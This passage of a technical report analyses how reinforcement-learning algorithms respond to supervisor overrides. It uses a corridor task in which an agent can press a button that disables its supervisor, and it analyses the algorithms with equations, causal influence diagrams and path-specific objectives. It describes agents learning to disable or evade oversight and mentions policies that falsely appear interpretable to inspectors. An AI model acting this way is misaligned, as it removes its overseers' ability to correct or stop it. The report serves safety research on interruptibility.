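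A solution needs a policy that picks the highest-valued action according to its own Q-values. Action 1 is always worth 2 and action 2 always −2, so such a policy never picks action 2. It must choose action 3 with some probability α (not the step size here) and action 1 otherwise.

If α is below 1, the supervisor stays out of it. Executing action 3 earns 1 and brings the agent back to the same choice, so

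Q(3) = 1 + 0.9 [ (1 − α) × 2 + α Q(3) ]

Solving for Q(3) gives 2 + 0.8/(1 − 0.9α), which is 2.8 when α is 0 and approaches 10 as α approaches 1. Action 3 is therefore always worth more than action 1, which is worth 2, so the policy should choose action 3 with certainty.

If the policy does so, α is 1 and the supervisor steps in. Executing action 3 now earns 1 and then leads to a forced action 2, so its value drops to 1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.8. Action 1 is now the best, and the policy ought to choose that instead. Whatever the policy, its own Q-values recommend a different one. (The published proof has a different formula for α below 1 and names action 2 as the best when α is 1, but neither slip affects the conclusion.)

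Training can be stable even though no solution exists. Suppose the agent picks its highest-valued action except for a tenth of its moves, which it makes at random. It then chooses action 3 with a probability of about 0.93. Because this is less than 1, the supervisor never steps in. The rewards of actions 1 and 2 cancel out because the agent picks them equally often, and the value of action 3 settles at 1/(1 − 0.84) = 6.25. When training ends and the engineer turns off the random moves, the agent chooses action 3 every time. The supervisor then forces action 2, and each episode ends immediately with a reward of −2.

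Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa would learn the same policy and face the same supervisor. Their objective has a solution here because they solve the task in which nobody intervenes, where action 3 is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Empirical Sarsa's equations, by contrast, are meant to account for later overrides, and no policy can satisfy them in this task.

### Off-policy and on-policy learning

Leike and colleagues had explained the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa in another way. They wrote that off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning are safely interruptible because it doesn't matter which policy generates the data, and that on-policy algorithms such as Sarsa are not, though a simple modification sometimes helps. Orseau and Armstrong also attributed Sarsa's failure to its learning on-policy.

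An experiment by Leike and colleagues fitted this view. They trained Rainbow, a neural-network agent that builds on Q-learning, on the task in which drinking whisky makes the agent act mostly at random. Rainbow drank the whisky with its usual update, and learned to walk around the flask when they replaced that update with Sarsa's. But the replacement both made the algorithm on-policy and put executed next actions into its targets, so the experiment could not show which change was responsible.

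Langlois and Everitt classify Virtual Sarsa as on-policy because it draws the next action from the agent's current policy, yet it ends up with the same Q-values as Q-learning, which is off-policy. They conclude that whether an algorithm is on-policy or off-policy does not predict how an agent adapts to overrides. Evolution strategies, which search for a policy by trial and error on total reward, are also on-policy but behave differently from both versions of Sarsa.

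Whether Virtual Sarsa is off-policy depends on which policy the agent is said to follow. With a supervisor present, this could be either the virtual or the empirical policy. A defender of the earlier view could call Virtual Sarsa off-policy because the supervisor's overrides help generate its data, while it learns the value of the policy without overrides. That fits the usual definition quite well, but it treats the empirical policy as the one the agent follows. Choosing between the two policies requires specifying where the next action in the target comes from, which is enough to predict the result without the label.

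An off-policy algorithm can also respond to overrides. Suppose an engineer has recordings of a robot that worked without a supervisor and wants to estimate how it would perform with one. The engineer runs Sarsa's update on the recordings but draws each next action from the policy with overrides. This is off-policy learning because the data come from one policy and the learned values are for another. In the corridor, this method would give Direct a value of 5 and rank the button higher.

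Even ordinary Q-learning disregards overrides only if the engineer records the action that was executed rather than the one the agent chose. Leike and colleagues had to change their code for this reason when they used Rainbow.

Logging the executed action is still not enough if the targets span several steps. Rainbow normally uses multi-step returns, which add up the rewards from several steps before adding an estimated value. In the corridor, a two-step target for Direct is 0 plus the agent's next reward, which is 10 if it gets to Go and 0 if the supervisor forces it to wait. The average is 5 for an agent that always tries to Go, so two-step Q-learning presses the button even though every entry in the log is correct. Leike and colleagues turned this feature off because with three-step returns the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky, which they described as partial on-policy behaviour.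 Engineers often use multi-step returns to speed up learning, but these returns can remove the property that keeps overrides from affecting what Q-learning learns.

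## Algorithms that search for reward: evolution strategies and policy gradients

Multi-step returns let overrides into Q-learning's estimates because they add up rewards that the agent collected while a supervisor was stepping in. Other algorithms rely on such sums entirely. They run a policy, total the reward it brings in, and change the policy so that the total goes up. Langlois and Everitt call this target the reward-maximisation objective:

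J(π) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

The average is over episodes as they ran, including any overrides. The policy with the highest J is the same one that Q-learning finds if there is no supervisor. When a supervisor can intervene, the policy with the highest J is the best one for the supervised task, and it will avoid the supervisor whenever doing so increases J.

### Black-box search

An evolution strategy is a simple way to maximize J. It starts with one set of policy parameters, makes a batch of random variations, runs each for some episodes, moves the parameters towards the variations that earned the most reward, and repeats. Researchers call this black-box search because the algorithm uses only each policy's parameters and total reward. It doesn't keep Q-values or need a record of states or actions.

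In the corridor, Direct averages a reward of 5 per episode and Detour averages 9, so an evolution strategy learns to press the button. A single episode can be misleading because Direct yields 10 half the time. UH-CMA-ES, the version that Langlois and Everitt tested, therefore starts with 100 evaluations per candidate and adjusts that number according to how noisy the rewards are. Over 100 episodes, the average for Direct is rarely more than 1 away from 5, which makes it easy to distinguish from Detour's 9.

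With an evolution strategy, the engineer can no longer influence the result by choosing which action to log, because the algorithm uses only total reward. In the corridor with both a supervisor and a worn motor, Q-learning oiled the motor and left the button alone because the engineer logged the two kinds of failure differently. Under an evolution strategy, the direct route averages a reward of 4 (the supervisor allows half of the attempts, and the motor completes four-fifths of those), the oil route also averages 4, and the button route averages 7, so the robot disables its supervisor and leaves the motor worn.

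Black-box search also accounts for an override on the next action, which Empirical Sarsa does not. When the corridor had no button but offered Creep, an action the supervisor always permits, Empirical Sarsa kept proposing Go. An evolution strategy settles on policies that propose Creep, because they earn 7 instead of 5.

Search on total reward can even exploit the exact point at which a supervisor reacts. In the task where Empirical Sarsa's equations have no solution, the supervisor steps in only if the policy chooses action 3 with certainty. A policy that chooses action 3 with probability α and action 1 otherwise has a value of (2 − α)/(1 − 0.9α). This is about 5.8 at α = 0.9 and 9.3 at α = 0.99, and it approaches 10 as α approaches 1. At α = 1 the value drops to −2. No policy is therefore optimal, but the search would push α towards 1 without reaching it.

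Langlois and Everitt note that direct reward maximisation is fairly rare in reinforcement learning, since ignoring the structure of the task makes the search much harder.

### REINFORCE with the sampled action in the log

Policy-gradient methods pursue the same objective but use more of the data. The policy has adjustable parameters w, such as the weights of a neural network, and the algorithm estimates which small change to w would raise J. The oldest of these methods is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. After each episode it makes this update for every step:

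w ← w + α G ∇ log π(a | s)

Here G is the return from that step onwards, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of parameter change that makes action a more likely in state s. Actions followed by a high return become more likely than actions followed by a low one.

With a supervisor present, *a* could be either the action the policy sampled or the action the agent executed. Langlois and Everitt did not work out either case, so the results below are derived from the definitions unless credited to others.

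Take a single decision with no later steps. The policy samples a, and the supervisor may replace it with the probabilities ρ, so the average reward for proposing a is R′(s, a), as defined earlier. This gives J = Σ_a π(a | s) R′(s, a). If the engineer logs a, the expected update (leaving out the step size) is

Σ_a π(a | s) R′(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s) = Σ_a R′(s, a) ∇π(a | s) = ∇J

The first equality holds because ∇ log π is ∇π divided by π. The second holds because ρ does not depend on the parameters. The same argument applies to longer episodes, because the probability of an episode is a product in which only the policy's factors depend on w. REINFORCE therefore follows an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the reward with overrides, and has the same target as an evolution strategy. In the corridor, its updates shift probability towards Detour.

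Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, proved a version of this for filters that move an unsafe action to the nearest safe one. They showed that the gradient is unbiased if the engineer evaluates log π at the action sampled before filtering and uses the filtered policy's advantage (how much better than average the outcome was).

The argument fails if the supervisor reads the policy, because ρ then changes with w. One example is the earlier supervisor who forces Wait with a probability equal to the agent's probability of taking Detour at Start. If p is the probability of Direct and the agent always tries to Go, Direct earns 10p on average, and J = 10p² + 9(1 − p). The slope of J is 20p − 9, so raising p increases J once p exceeds 0.45. REINFORCE compares 10p with 9 and raises p only if p is already above 0.9. It uses the reward that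 Direct earns under the current policy and does not account for the fact that the supervisor would intervene less if the agent took Direct more often. An evolution strategy that started at p = 0.6 would move to Direct, while REINFORCE would move to Detour.

### REINFORCE with the executed action in the log

If the engineer logs the executed action b, the expected update becomes

Σ_b P_A(b | π, s) R(s, b) ∇ log π(b | s) = Σ_b [ P_A(b | π, s) / π(b | s) ] R(s, b) ∇π(b | s)

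The ratio in brackets gives more weight to actions that the supervisor forces and less weight to those it blocks. The weighted expression is in general no longer the gradient of J.

Suppose that in the corridor the reward is 20 for Go and 10 for Wait, and the policy proposes each half the time. The supervisor still forces Wait half the time, so the agent executes Go in a quarter of the episodes and Wait in three quarters. The update pushes towards Go with a strength of 0.25 × 20 / 0.5 = 10 and towards Wait with a strength of 0.75 × 10 / 0.5 = 15. The policy therefore learns to wait, even though the average reward is 15 for proposing Go and 10 for proposing Wait. With the original rewards of 10 and 0, the strengths are 5 and 0, and the policy learns to go.

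Adding 10 to every reward does not change which action is better. It also does not change what a policy gradient algorithm learns on average if the log records the actions the agent sampled, because the extra updates cancel out. They do not cancel when the supervisor chose some of the logged actions. A forced action becomes more likely if its return is positive, as if the agent were imitating its supervisor, and less likely if its return is negative. Adding a constant to every reward can therefore change whether the agent learns to repeat the supervisor's choices or avoid them.

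Logging the executed action kept Q-learning away from the button, but it does not keep REINFORCE away. Nobody overrides the choice at Start, so both logs record the same action there. In both logs, the return after Direct also reflects the forced Wait. With the original rewards, that return averages 5, compared with 9 for Detour.

An engineer who knows the override rule can still get an unbiased gradient of J from executed actions, by using log P_A(b | π, s) in the update instead of log π(b | s). *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026), which uses a language model to guide simulated robots during training, works this out for a mixture of the same form as Orseau and Armstrong's interruptions. Each executed action then counts with the weight

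(1 − θI(s)) π(b | s) / P_A(b | π, s)

This weight is the probability that the action came from the agent's own policy. Suppose a robot at the cliff edge would back away half the time on its own, and the operator makes it back away with probability 0.9. It then backs away with a total probability of 0.95. Only 0.05 of that comes from its own policy, so each such step counts for a nineteenth of a normal one. If the intervention is certain, the weight is zero and the step contributes nothing to the policy update. The paper warns that a policy can stay unreliable in states that often trigger interventions, and mentions the common remedy of training the policy to imitate the intervening controller on those steps.

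### A bandit that inverts the policy's preferences

Langlois and Everitt ran REINFORCE on one task, in an appendix. The task is a three-armed bandit, meaning a single choice between three actions with no later steps. The arms pay 1, 0 and −1. The override favours whichever arms the policy makes unlikely:

P_A(a | π) = exp(−3π(a)) / Σ_b exp(−3π(b))

They trained each algorithm 100 times. The executed probabilities below follow from the formula, and the other figures are theirs.

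| Algorithm | Final policy (arms paying 1, 0, −1) | Executed probabilities | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa, Empirical Sarsa | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.02, 0.49, 0.49 | −0.46 |
| UH-CMA-ES | 0.02, 0.33, 0.65 | 0.65, 0.26, 0.10 | 0.55 |
| REINFORCE | 0.51, 0.49, 0.00 | 0.15, 0.16, 0.69 | −0.54 |

The value learners correctly learn that the first arm gives the highest reward and always request it, so the override almost always gives them a different arm. Empirical Sarsa does no better than the others because it has no later step in which to account for the override. The evolution strategy learns to request arms other than the one with the highest reward. It requests the middle arm a third of the time, which yields more than the 0.46 it would get by always requesting the worst arm.

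REINFORCE did worse than picking arms at random, which would earn 0. Langlois and Everitt observe that it behaves differently from all the other algorithms they analysed, and leave a precise characterisation to future work. They give settings for the other four algorithms but not for REINFORCE.

The derivations above explain part of the result. The override here acts on the policy's probabilities, not on a sampled arm. If the log held a separately sampled arm, the reward would not depend on that arm and the expected update would be zero. If the log held the executed arm, the plain update would keep pushing towards the first arm and end at a reward of −0.46, like the value learners. Many implementations subtract the average reward from each return to reduce noise. With the executed arm in the log, the policy then settles at about two-thirds on the first arm and one-third on the second, for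 a reward of about −0.58. The published policy is also mixed, but its numbers are different, and some detail of the implementation probably explains the difference.

### Actor-critic methods

Whole-episode returns are noisy, so most modern policy-gradient methods replace part of the return with a learned estimate. The policy is called the actor, and the estimator is called the critic. After each step, the update makes the actor's action more likely if the outcome was better than the critic predicted, and less likely if it was worse.

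A critic that learns from executed trajectories, including the next action the agent actually took, learns the values of the empirical policy. *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* proves this for its own critic, which uses the same equation as Empirical Sarsa and converges to the Q-values of the policy with interventions. With such a critic, the actor in the corridor learns to press the button. The paper also proves that its actor reaches the optimal policy, but only if the guided policy does at least as well as the unguided one in every state. This condition is reasonable for a helpful guide, but the corridor's supervisor does not meet it because he or she halves the reward.

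Conrad and colleagues combine several of these choices in their drone simulations. They use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an actor-critic method that limits how far each update can move the policy. They store the proposed action and set the actor's advantage to zero on overridden steps, so that the result of the supervisor's action neither reinforces nor discourages the action the actor proposed. The critic still learns from the executed trajectory. If they trained an agent this way in the corridor, the forced Wait would not directly change its preference for Go, but the critic would lower its value for the corridor and the actor would learn to avoid the corridor at Start. Their drones cannot learn to avoid interruptions, because a random schedule sets the time and length of each one regardless of how the drone flies.

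An actor-critic agent can also disregard overrides. If the engineer logs executed actions but the critic's target uses a next action drawn afresh from the actor, the critic's equation is the same as Virtual Sarsa's, and an actor that follows the critic's Q-values will take Direct. This result is also a derivation. The difference in code can be small. For example, if Markgraf and colleagues stopped passing the next action through their filter, their critic's targets would not account for later corrections.

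Markgraf and colleagues proved that, for a common family of methods whose critic estimates only the values of states, treating the filter as part of the environment or as part of the policy produces identical updates from start to finish. Either way, the critic receives the same states and rewards, and the actor's update uses the sampled action.

### Reweighting to remove the overrides

A critic that has only executed trajectories can still estimate what would have happened without overrides. The method is importance weighting, a standard way to correct for data that came from a different policy. Its application here is a derivation. Each executed action b receives the weight

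π(b | s) / P_A(b | π, s)

In the corridor, an agent that always proposes Go executes it half the time, so Go has a weight of 1/0.5 = 2 and the forced Wait has a weight of 0. The estimate for Direct is ½ × 2 × 10 + ½ × 0 × 0 = 10, which is its value without a supervisor, so the agent does not press the button. The same weights also correct REINFORCE when the log contains the executed action, because P_A cancels out and leaves the gradient of the reward without overrides. In the inverting bandit, REINFORCE would then learn to propose the first arm and earn −0.46, as Q-learning does.

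Like Q-learning, the method needs the supervisor to at least occasionally let through every action the policy might take. If the supervisor always forces Wait, the estimate for Direct is 0, whatever the weights. The engineer also has to know P_A. This is feasible for Orseau and Armstrong's interruptions, since the trigger and the obedience probability are part of the agent's design. It is harder when a person decides on the spot whether to intervene.

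The estimates also become noisy when the supervisor rarely permits an action. If the supervisor allows Go once in a hundred attempts, that one episode gets a weight of 100. Weights multiply across steps, so if the supervisor allows the agent's action half the time on each of ten successive steps, the few episodes without intervention each get a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Engineers often cap such weights to keep training stable. In the corridor, a cap of 1 lowers the estimate for Direct back to 5, and the agent presses the button again.

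### What engineers train on behind a safety filter

Krasowski and colleagues compared these records by training five algorithms, with ten random seeds each, to stabilise a simulated quadrotor while a filter corrected unsafe actions. Averaged over the algorithms, training on the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, whether the filter substituted a random safe action or the nearest safe one. Training on the executed action, alone or together with the penalised proposal, seemed to help only with the nearest-action filter and lowered performance with the random-action filter. These averages pool on-policy and off-policy algorithms, so they cannot confirm the expectation that each kind learns best from a different record.

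Recent sources still differ on which action to train the critic on. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends the executed action, because otherwise the critic "assigns outcomes to actions that were never actually applied". *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the filter as part of the environment and trains the critic on the proposed action. Both can be right, since the first critic predicts what follows from executing an action and the second predicts what follows from proposing it. Problems arise when an actor uses the first kind of critic to choose proposals without accounting for the filter, which is how Empirical Sarsa came to prefer Go over Creep. *SmoothRL* (2026) avoids this mismatch for robots that blend successive commands into one movement. Its critic evaluates the blended action, and the actor's update traces the result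 back to each contributing command.

Training on proposals also has a weakness, which Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing, in which a filter may turn many different unsafe proposals into the same safe action. These proposals all earn the same reward, so the critic learns the same value for each, and the actor gets no gradient toward the ones closer to being safe. In *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, aliasing sometimes stopped learning altogether when it affected much of the action range early in training. A penalty that grows with the size of the filter's correction restores the gradient. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such a penalty. It uses proposals to train the policy and executed actions to train a model that predicts how the environment responds.

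*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) makes a related criticism of filters that take over abruptly. When this happens, the executed action no longer depends on the policy, so the agent learns little about how to avoid the next intervention. The proposed method phases the filter in gradually to preserve the learning signal. *FAITH* (2026) applies PPO to the policy's proposed actions and the filtered system's returns, so that the policy adapts to the interventions without a safety term in the reward.

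These designers want the agent to adapt. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) supports this theoretically. It shows that if a filter prevents every safety violation and otherwise restricts the agent as little as possible, an agent trained behind it converges to the best policy that respects the safety constraints. This holds only while the filter stays in place. An agent that presses the corridor's button also brings the number of interventions to zero, so a falling number is not always a sign of progress, though engineers who count interventions usually read it that way.

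## What causal influence diagrams show about each algorithm

We can calculate from an algorithm's equations whether it presses the corridor's button, but each new task needs a new calculation. A causal influence diagram is quicker to check, though less detailed. It shows only which variables affect which others, but that is often enough to tell whether an agent could gain anything by adapting to overrides.

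### How to read a diagram

The warehouse robot makes a small example if we give it a weather forecast:

Weather → Forecast → Trip

Weather → Shutdown → Reward

Trip → Shutdown

Trip → Reward

Trip, the robot's choice between going outside and staying in, is a decision node, drawn as a square. Reward is a utility node, drawn as a diamond. The agent's task is to maximize the expected total of the utility nodes. Weather, Forecast and Shutdown are chance nodes, which describe the rest of the world. The arrows never form a loop.

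An arrow into a chance or utility node means that one variable directly affects another. An arrow from a variable into a decision node is an information link, which means that the agent knows the variable's value when it decides. For example, a robot knows the forecast but not the weather if only the forecast has an arrow into its decision node.

The diagram leaves out all the numbers. If it rains half the time, a robot that ignores the forecast earns at most 0.6 per trip, by sorting boxes indoors. If the forecast is always right, a robot that uses it can average 0.8 by carrying boxes on dry days, for a reward of 1, and sorting on wet days.

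The diagram is causal because we can also use its arrows to predict the effect of an intervention, in which somebody sets a variable from outside. An operator who sees that the robot has shut down can infer that it is raining, but shutting the robot down by hand does not make it rain. To represent a manual shutdown, we delete the arrows into Shutdown, fix its value and recompute the variables downstream, here only Reward. Data on how often shutdowns and rain occur together could not distinguish observing a shutdown from causing one. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues point to a result that some incentives can only be inferred from a causal model.

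Analysts originally used influence diagrams to help people make better decisions. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) instead used them to predict what a trained system will do. The approach is still in use. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), for example, uses it to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

### Response incentives and control incentives

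An agent has a response incentive on a variable if, under every optimal policy, intervening on the variable would change the agent's decision in at least some circumstances. The robot has a response incentive on Weather, although it never observes the weather directly, because changing the weather changes the forecast and the optimal policy follows the forecast.

To find response incentives in a graph, we first delete every information link that cannot help the agent choose. These are links from variables that carry no further information about the utilities the decision affects, once we know the decision and everything else the agent observes. A response incentive on a variable is possible if a directed path from that variable to the decision remains.

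Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In their example, race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the student's education, and education affects grades. Gender affects none of these, so its link to the prediction is removed from the diagram. The path from race through high school to the prediction remains, so the predictor has a response incentive on race even though race is not one of its inputs. Withholding the name of the school from the predictor removes this path.

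An instrumental control incentive concerns what an agent gains by influencing a variable. The test is to give the variable X the value it would have had under some other decision d, and leave the agent's actual decision in place everywhere else. The agent has a control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some choice of d changes the expected utility:

E[ U with X set to its value under d ] ≠ E[ U ]

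An agent has a control incentive on a variable X only if the graph contains a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. The robot would gain from dry weather, but it has no control incentive on Weather because no arrow leads there from Trip. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for each click. The posts influence users' opinions, and opinions influence clicks, so the system has a control incentive on opinions. It might learn to show posts that stir up emotion because emotional users are easier to predict. If the designers reward the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from users' original opinions, the path through the influenced opinions disappears.

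Both graphical tests are as precise as a test can be without using numbers. If the required path is missing, no choice of numbers can create the incentive. If the path is present, at least one choice creates it, and the diagram "admits" the incentive.

Neither incentive is good or bad in itself. Everitt and colleagues point out that designers may want a system with a response incentive on its shutdown button, so that it shuts down when asked. An incentive to respond to the pattern of overrides is usually less desirable.

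### Overrides in the diagram

Langlois and Everitt put P_A, the function that describes the overrides, into the graph as a variable in its own right. They also treat the choice of the whole policy as one decision, made before the episode starts. For the corridor task, the arrows are:

- from P_A to the policy
- from P_A and the policy to the first action and to the second action
- from the first action to the first reward and to the corridor state, which includes whether the agent has pressed the button
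- from the corridor state to the second action
- from the second action to the second reward

The actions here are the executed ones. The arrow from P_A to the policy means only that training under a different supervisor may produce a different policy. A learning algorithm usually has no description of its supervisor, but even one that learns purely from experience defines a mapping from P_A to policies.

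That arrow can help the agent only if P_A still affects the rewards once the policy is fixed, which requires a path that bypasses the policy. A response incentive on P_A therefore needs two directed paths from P_A to the same reward, one through the policy and one around it. Langlois and Everitt call these the control path and the information path. The agent gains by responding to P_A because it can control the variable where the two paths meet.

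Pressing the button corresponds to this pair:

Control path: P_A → policy → first action → corridor state → second action → second reward

Information path: P_A → second action → second reward

The control path passes through a state before the paths meet at the second action. This is an adversarial state incentive, a tendency to steer towards states where overrides are weaker or absent, for example by hiding from a supervisor.

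The control path can also skip the state:

Control path: P_A → policy → second action → second reward

Information path: P_A → second action → second reward

An adversarial policy incentive is a tendency to shape the policy itself so that it does not trigger an override. An agent in the corridor does this when it proposes Creep because the supervisor always permits it. The agent changes only the action it proposes and leaves its situation as it was. Langlois and Everitt also mention a policy whose internal structure falsely appears interpretable to an overseer who inspects it.

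The response incentive on P_A shows whether the states an agent tries to reach can depend on the overrides. A control incentive on future states would not have distinguished the algorithms, because every agent that plans beyond one step has one. Even a Q-learning agent that ignores its supervisor acts to reach states with higher rewards.

### The diagram for each objective

An evolution strategy maximises the reward the agent collects with the supervisor present. Its diagram is the one above, with no arrows removed, and admits both adversarial incentives.

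Q-learning's diagram has no arrows from P_A to the actions, which depend only on the policy because the Bellman optimality equation contains no overrides. P_A still has an arrow to the policy, but no information path runs around it, so the diagram admits neither adversarial incentive. Virtual Sarsa has the same diagram because its equations have the same solution.

For Empirical Sarsa, Langlois and Everitt draw the diagram for the first step only, holding the policy for later steps fixed. P_A has an arrow to the second action but not to the first, because the algorithm's equations account only for later overrides. The agent can control the corridor state, which determines the second action together with P_A, so the diagram admits an adversarial state incentive. It admits no adversarial policy incentive, because P_A does not affect the only action that the current choice directly controls.

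The diagram also depends on which action the engineer logs. If a Q-learning agent learns from its proposed actions, overrides become part of what follows a proposal, so P_A has arrows to the rewards and the next states. A control path through the proposed action then meets the information path at the reward, either directly or through a state, so both incentives return.

| Algorithm | Where overrides appear in the problem it optimises | Adversarial policy incentive | Adversarial state incentive |
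|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategies | Every step | Yes | Yes |
| Q-learning, executed action logged | Nowhere | No | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | Nowhere | No | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | Later steps only | No | Yes |
| Q-learning, proposed action logged | Every step | Yes | Yes |

"Yes" means that the diagram admits the incentive. This report derives the row for proposed actions by assuming that the override depends only on the state and the proposal. The rest of the classification comes from Langlois and Everitt. They do not classify REINFORCE, but it belongs in the same row as evolution strategies when the engineer logs sampled actions and the supervisor responds only to those actions. When the engineer logs executed actions, the right diagram isn't obvious.

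The bandit that inverts the policy's preferences tests the table. Because it has a single choice and no later states, only an adversarial policy incentive can make a difference there. Of the algorithms Langlois and Everitt classify, only the evolution strategy should therefore adapt to the override, which matches their results.

### The problem an algorithm optimises and the process that produces its data

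All of these agents trained under the same supervisor, and the overrides affected all of their data. A diagram of how the data was generated would therefore have arrows from P_A to the executed actions for every algorithm, and would wrongly show Q-learning as having both adversarial incentives.

Langlois and Everitt's diagrams depict the problem that each algorithm in effect optimises. To draw one, we first have to work out which problem the algorithm's final policy solves, and watching a training run is not enough to do this. For Q-learning, we know the problem from the proof about its equation, so the diagram doesn't replace the proof. But the diagram clearly shows the distinction between two ways of adapting to overrides, which is easy to miss in the equations, and it gives a conclusion that holds for every task with the same structure.

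A causal influence diagram with a single decision cannot fully represent Empirical Sarsa's objective. Such a diagram describes an optimisation problem, in which the agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility. Under Empirical Sarsa's objective, the policy must instead be the best choice now, given that the agent will follow that same policy later under the supervisor's overrides. A diagram can show the first step if the later policy is held fixed, but it then leaves out the requirement that the two policies match.

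That requirement resembles an equilibrium in a game, where each player's choice must be the best response to the others'. Here the players would be the same agent at different times. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) explains that an ordinary influence diagram covers only one decision-maker, and strategic interaction needs a multi-agent version. A multi-agent diagram might suit Empirical Sarsa better. It would at least make the earlier oddities less surprising, because a game can have several equilibria, as in the corridor whose supervisor reads the policy, or none, as in the task with three actions.

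### Why an incentive is not yet a prediction

An engineer can learn more from a missing path than from one that is present. If the corridor's supervisor steps in at most 5% of the time, Direct is worth at least 9.5 to an evolution strategy and Detour is worth 9, so the agent leaves the button alone. The diagram would be the same if the supervisor stepped in half the time. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria cannot compare the strengths of incentives.

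The paths also do not show whether an agent will avoid overrides or come to depend on them, despite the word "adversarial". A self-driving car trained with an evolution strategy can learn to rely on its supervisor's corrections through the same control and information paths that lead another agent to disable its supervisor. If P_A describes damage to an agent's motor, the same paths make the agent avoid that damage.

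The incentives a diagram shows depend on what the modeller includes in it. P_A has no incoming arrows, which means the supervisor follows a fixed rule that the agent cannot change. The button fits this assumption because the rule can be "do not intervene once the agent has pressed the button". If a robot could gradually talk its supervisor out of intervening, the modeller would have to include the supervisor's attitude in the state, or the diagram would show no incentive to persuade the supervisor.

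*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) gives a more troubling example, which it credits to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. A Q-learning agent makes a choice that affects the next state, which affects the reward. If we model the whole learner as an agent that maximises reward, it has a control incentive on the next state. We could equally treat the agent as the part of the program that looks up Q-values and picks the highest. Its utility is then the Q-value of its choice, which depends only on the current state and the choice. The agent now has no control incentive on the next state, because the next state is not on the path from choice to utility.

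Both diagrams describe the same physical system. In the second, a Q-learning agent that logs proposed actions would disable its supervisor without having a control incentive on the override, because pressing the button would only be a side effect of choosing the higher number. Carey suggests that more basic causal assumptions, like those in *Discovering Agents*, might settle which variables count as decisions, but finds that these assumptions also depend on how the modeller divides up the system.

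Carey uses a separate concept, the impact incentive, to describe side effects. An agent has an impact incentive on a variable if every optimal policy shifts that variable noticeably from its value under some baseline policy, whether or not the shift helps the agent. The graphical condition is that the variable and some utility are both downstream of the decision. In the second drawing of the Q-learning agent, the next state meets this condition but not the one for a control incentive.

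The criteria also cover only one decision at a time. Langlois and Everitt handle this by treating the policy as the decision, but an engineer may want to know what an agent gains at a particular step. Carey shows that the answer can depend on the agent's other choices. Suppose a lock opens only for the code 9-9. The agent has a control incentive on the second digit if it entered 9 first, but not if it entered 8, because the lock will then stay shut whatever the second digit is. Similarly, an agent in the corridor that would choose Wait anyway gains nothing by disabling an override that forces it to wait. We can still use the graph to rule out an incentive. Carey proves that if we turn every other decision into a chance node and the required path is missing, the incentive is absent whatever the agent does at those decisions.

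The definitions describe optimal policies, but a trained agent's policy may not be optimal. Q-learning has no incentive to press the button, but it may press it by accident or because its estimates are still wrong. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), which proposes a way to build incentives into personal AI assistants, calls this kind of incentive analysis descriptive. It argues that an incentive changes behaviour only if it enters the agent's decision problem, regardless of how anyone describes it. That fits Q-learning, since the supervisor is not part of the problem the agent solves.

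### Removing a path on purpose

If incentives follow paths, a designer can try to remove an incentive by cutting its path. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) applies this idea to "delicate state", a part of the world for which it is hard to write down a good reward and which deliberate influence can easily damage, such as a person's political views. The method trains the agent on the effects its actions have through paths that avoid the delicate state, rather than rewarding it for producing the right views. It scores an action by computing the return as though the delicate variable had taken a value that does not depend on that action.

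In their smallest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round gives a reward of 1. The short way gives 10, but a person is standing on the path beside a river, and the agent can pass only by pushing the person in. An ordinary agent does so and collects 10. The path-specific agent scores each plan as though the person stays on the path, so the short way is worth nothing and it takes the long way. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the path-specific agent takes the short way, because it still responds to the state it observes.

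Applying the same method to the corridor, we can derive an agent with an adversarial policy incentive but no adversarial state incentive. This combination is missing from the table and is the reverse of Empirical Sarsa's. The delicate variable is whether the override is on, and we score every action as though it stays on. Direct is worth 5, while Detour is worth −1 + 5 = 4 because pressing the button no longer affects the score, so the agent takes Direct. If the corridor also offers Creep, the agent proposes it, because it still takes the supervisor into account when choosing its actions.

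Cutting the path removes the agent's incentive to disable the override, but also its incentive to protect it. If the agent presses the button by accident, it carries on without supervision and has no reason to switch the override back on. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate variable to be stable, meaning that behaviour not aimed at it rarely causes harm. A button under a cover might meet this requirement, but one in the middle of the direct route would not, because the agent would press it on every trip.

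In their experiment with a simulated recommendation system, users' preferences were not stable, because users became more interested in whatever topics the system showed them. Path-specific training slowed this drift without noticeably reducing the system's accuracy, but did not stop it. Preferences drifted somewhat even when the system chose topics at random.

The method also requires an estimate of what value the delicate variable would have taken had the agent acted differently. Beyond a single step, no experiment can measure this without further assumptions, because it combines the results of two different actions in one episode. A simulator can compute it; for the corridor, designers could simulate the override staying on after the agent presses the button. Farquhar and colleagues also suggest simpler substitutes, such as holding the variable at its current value.

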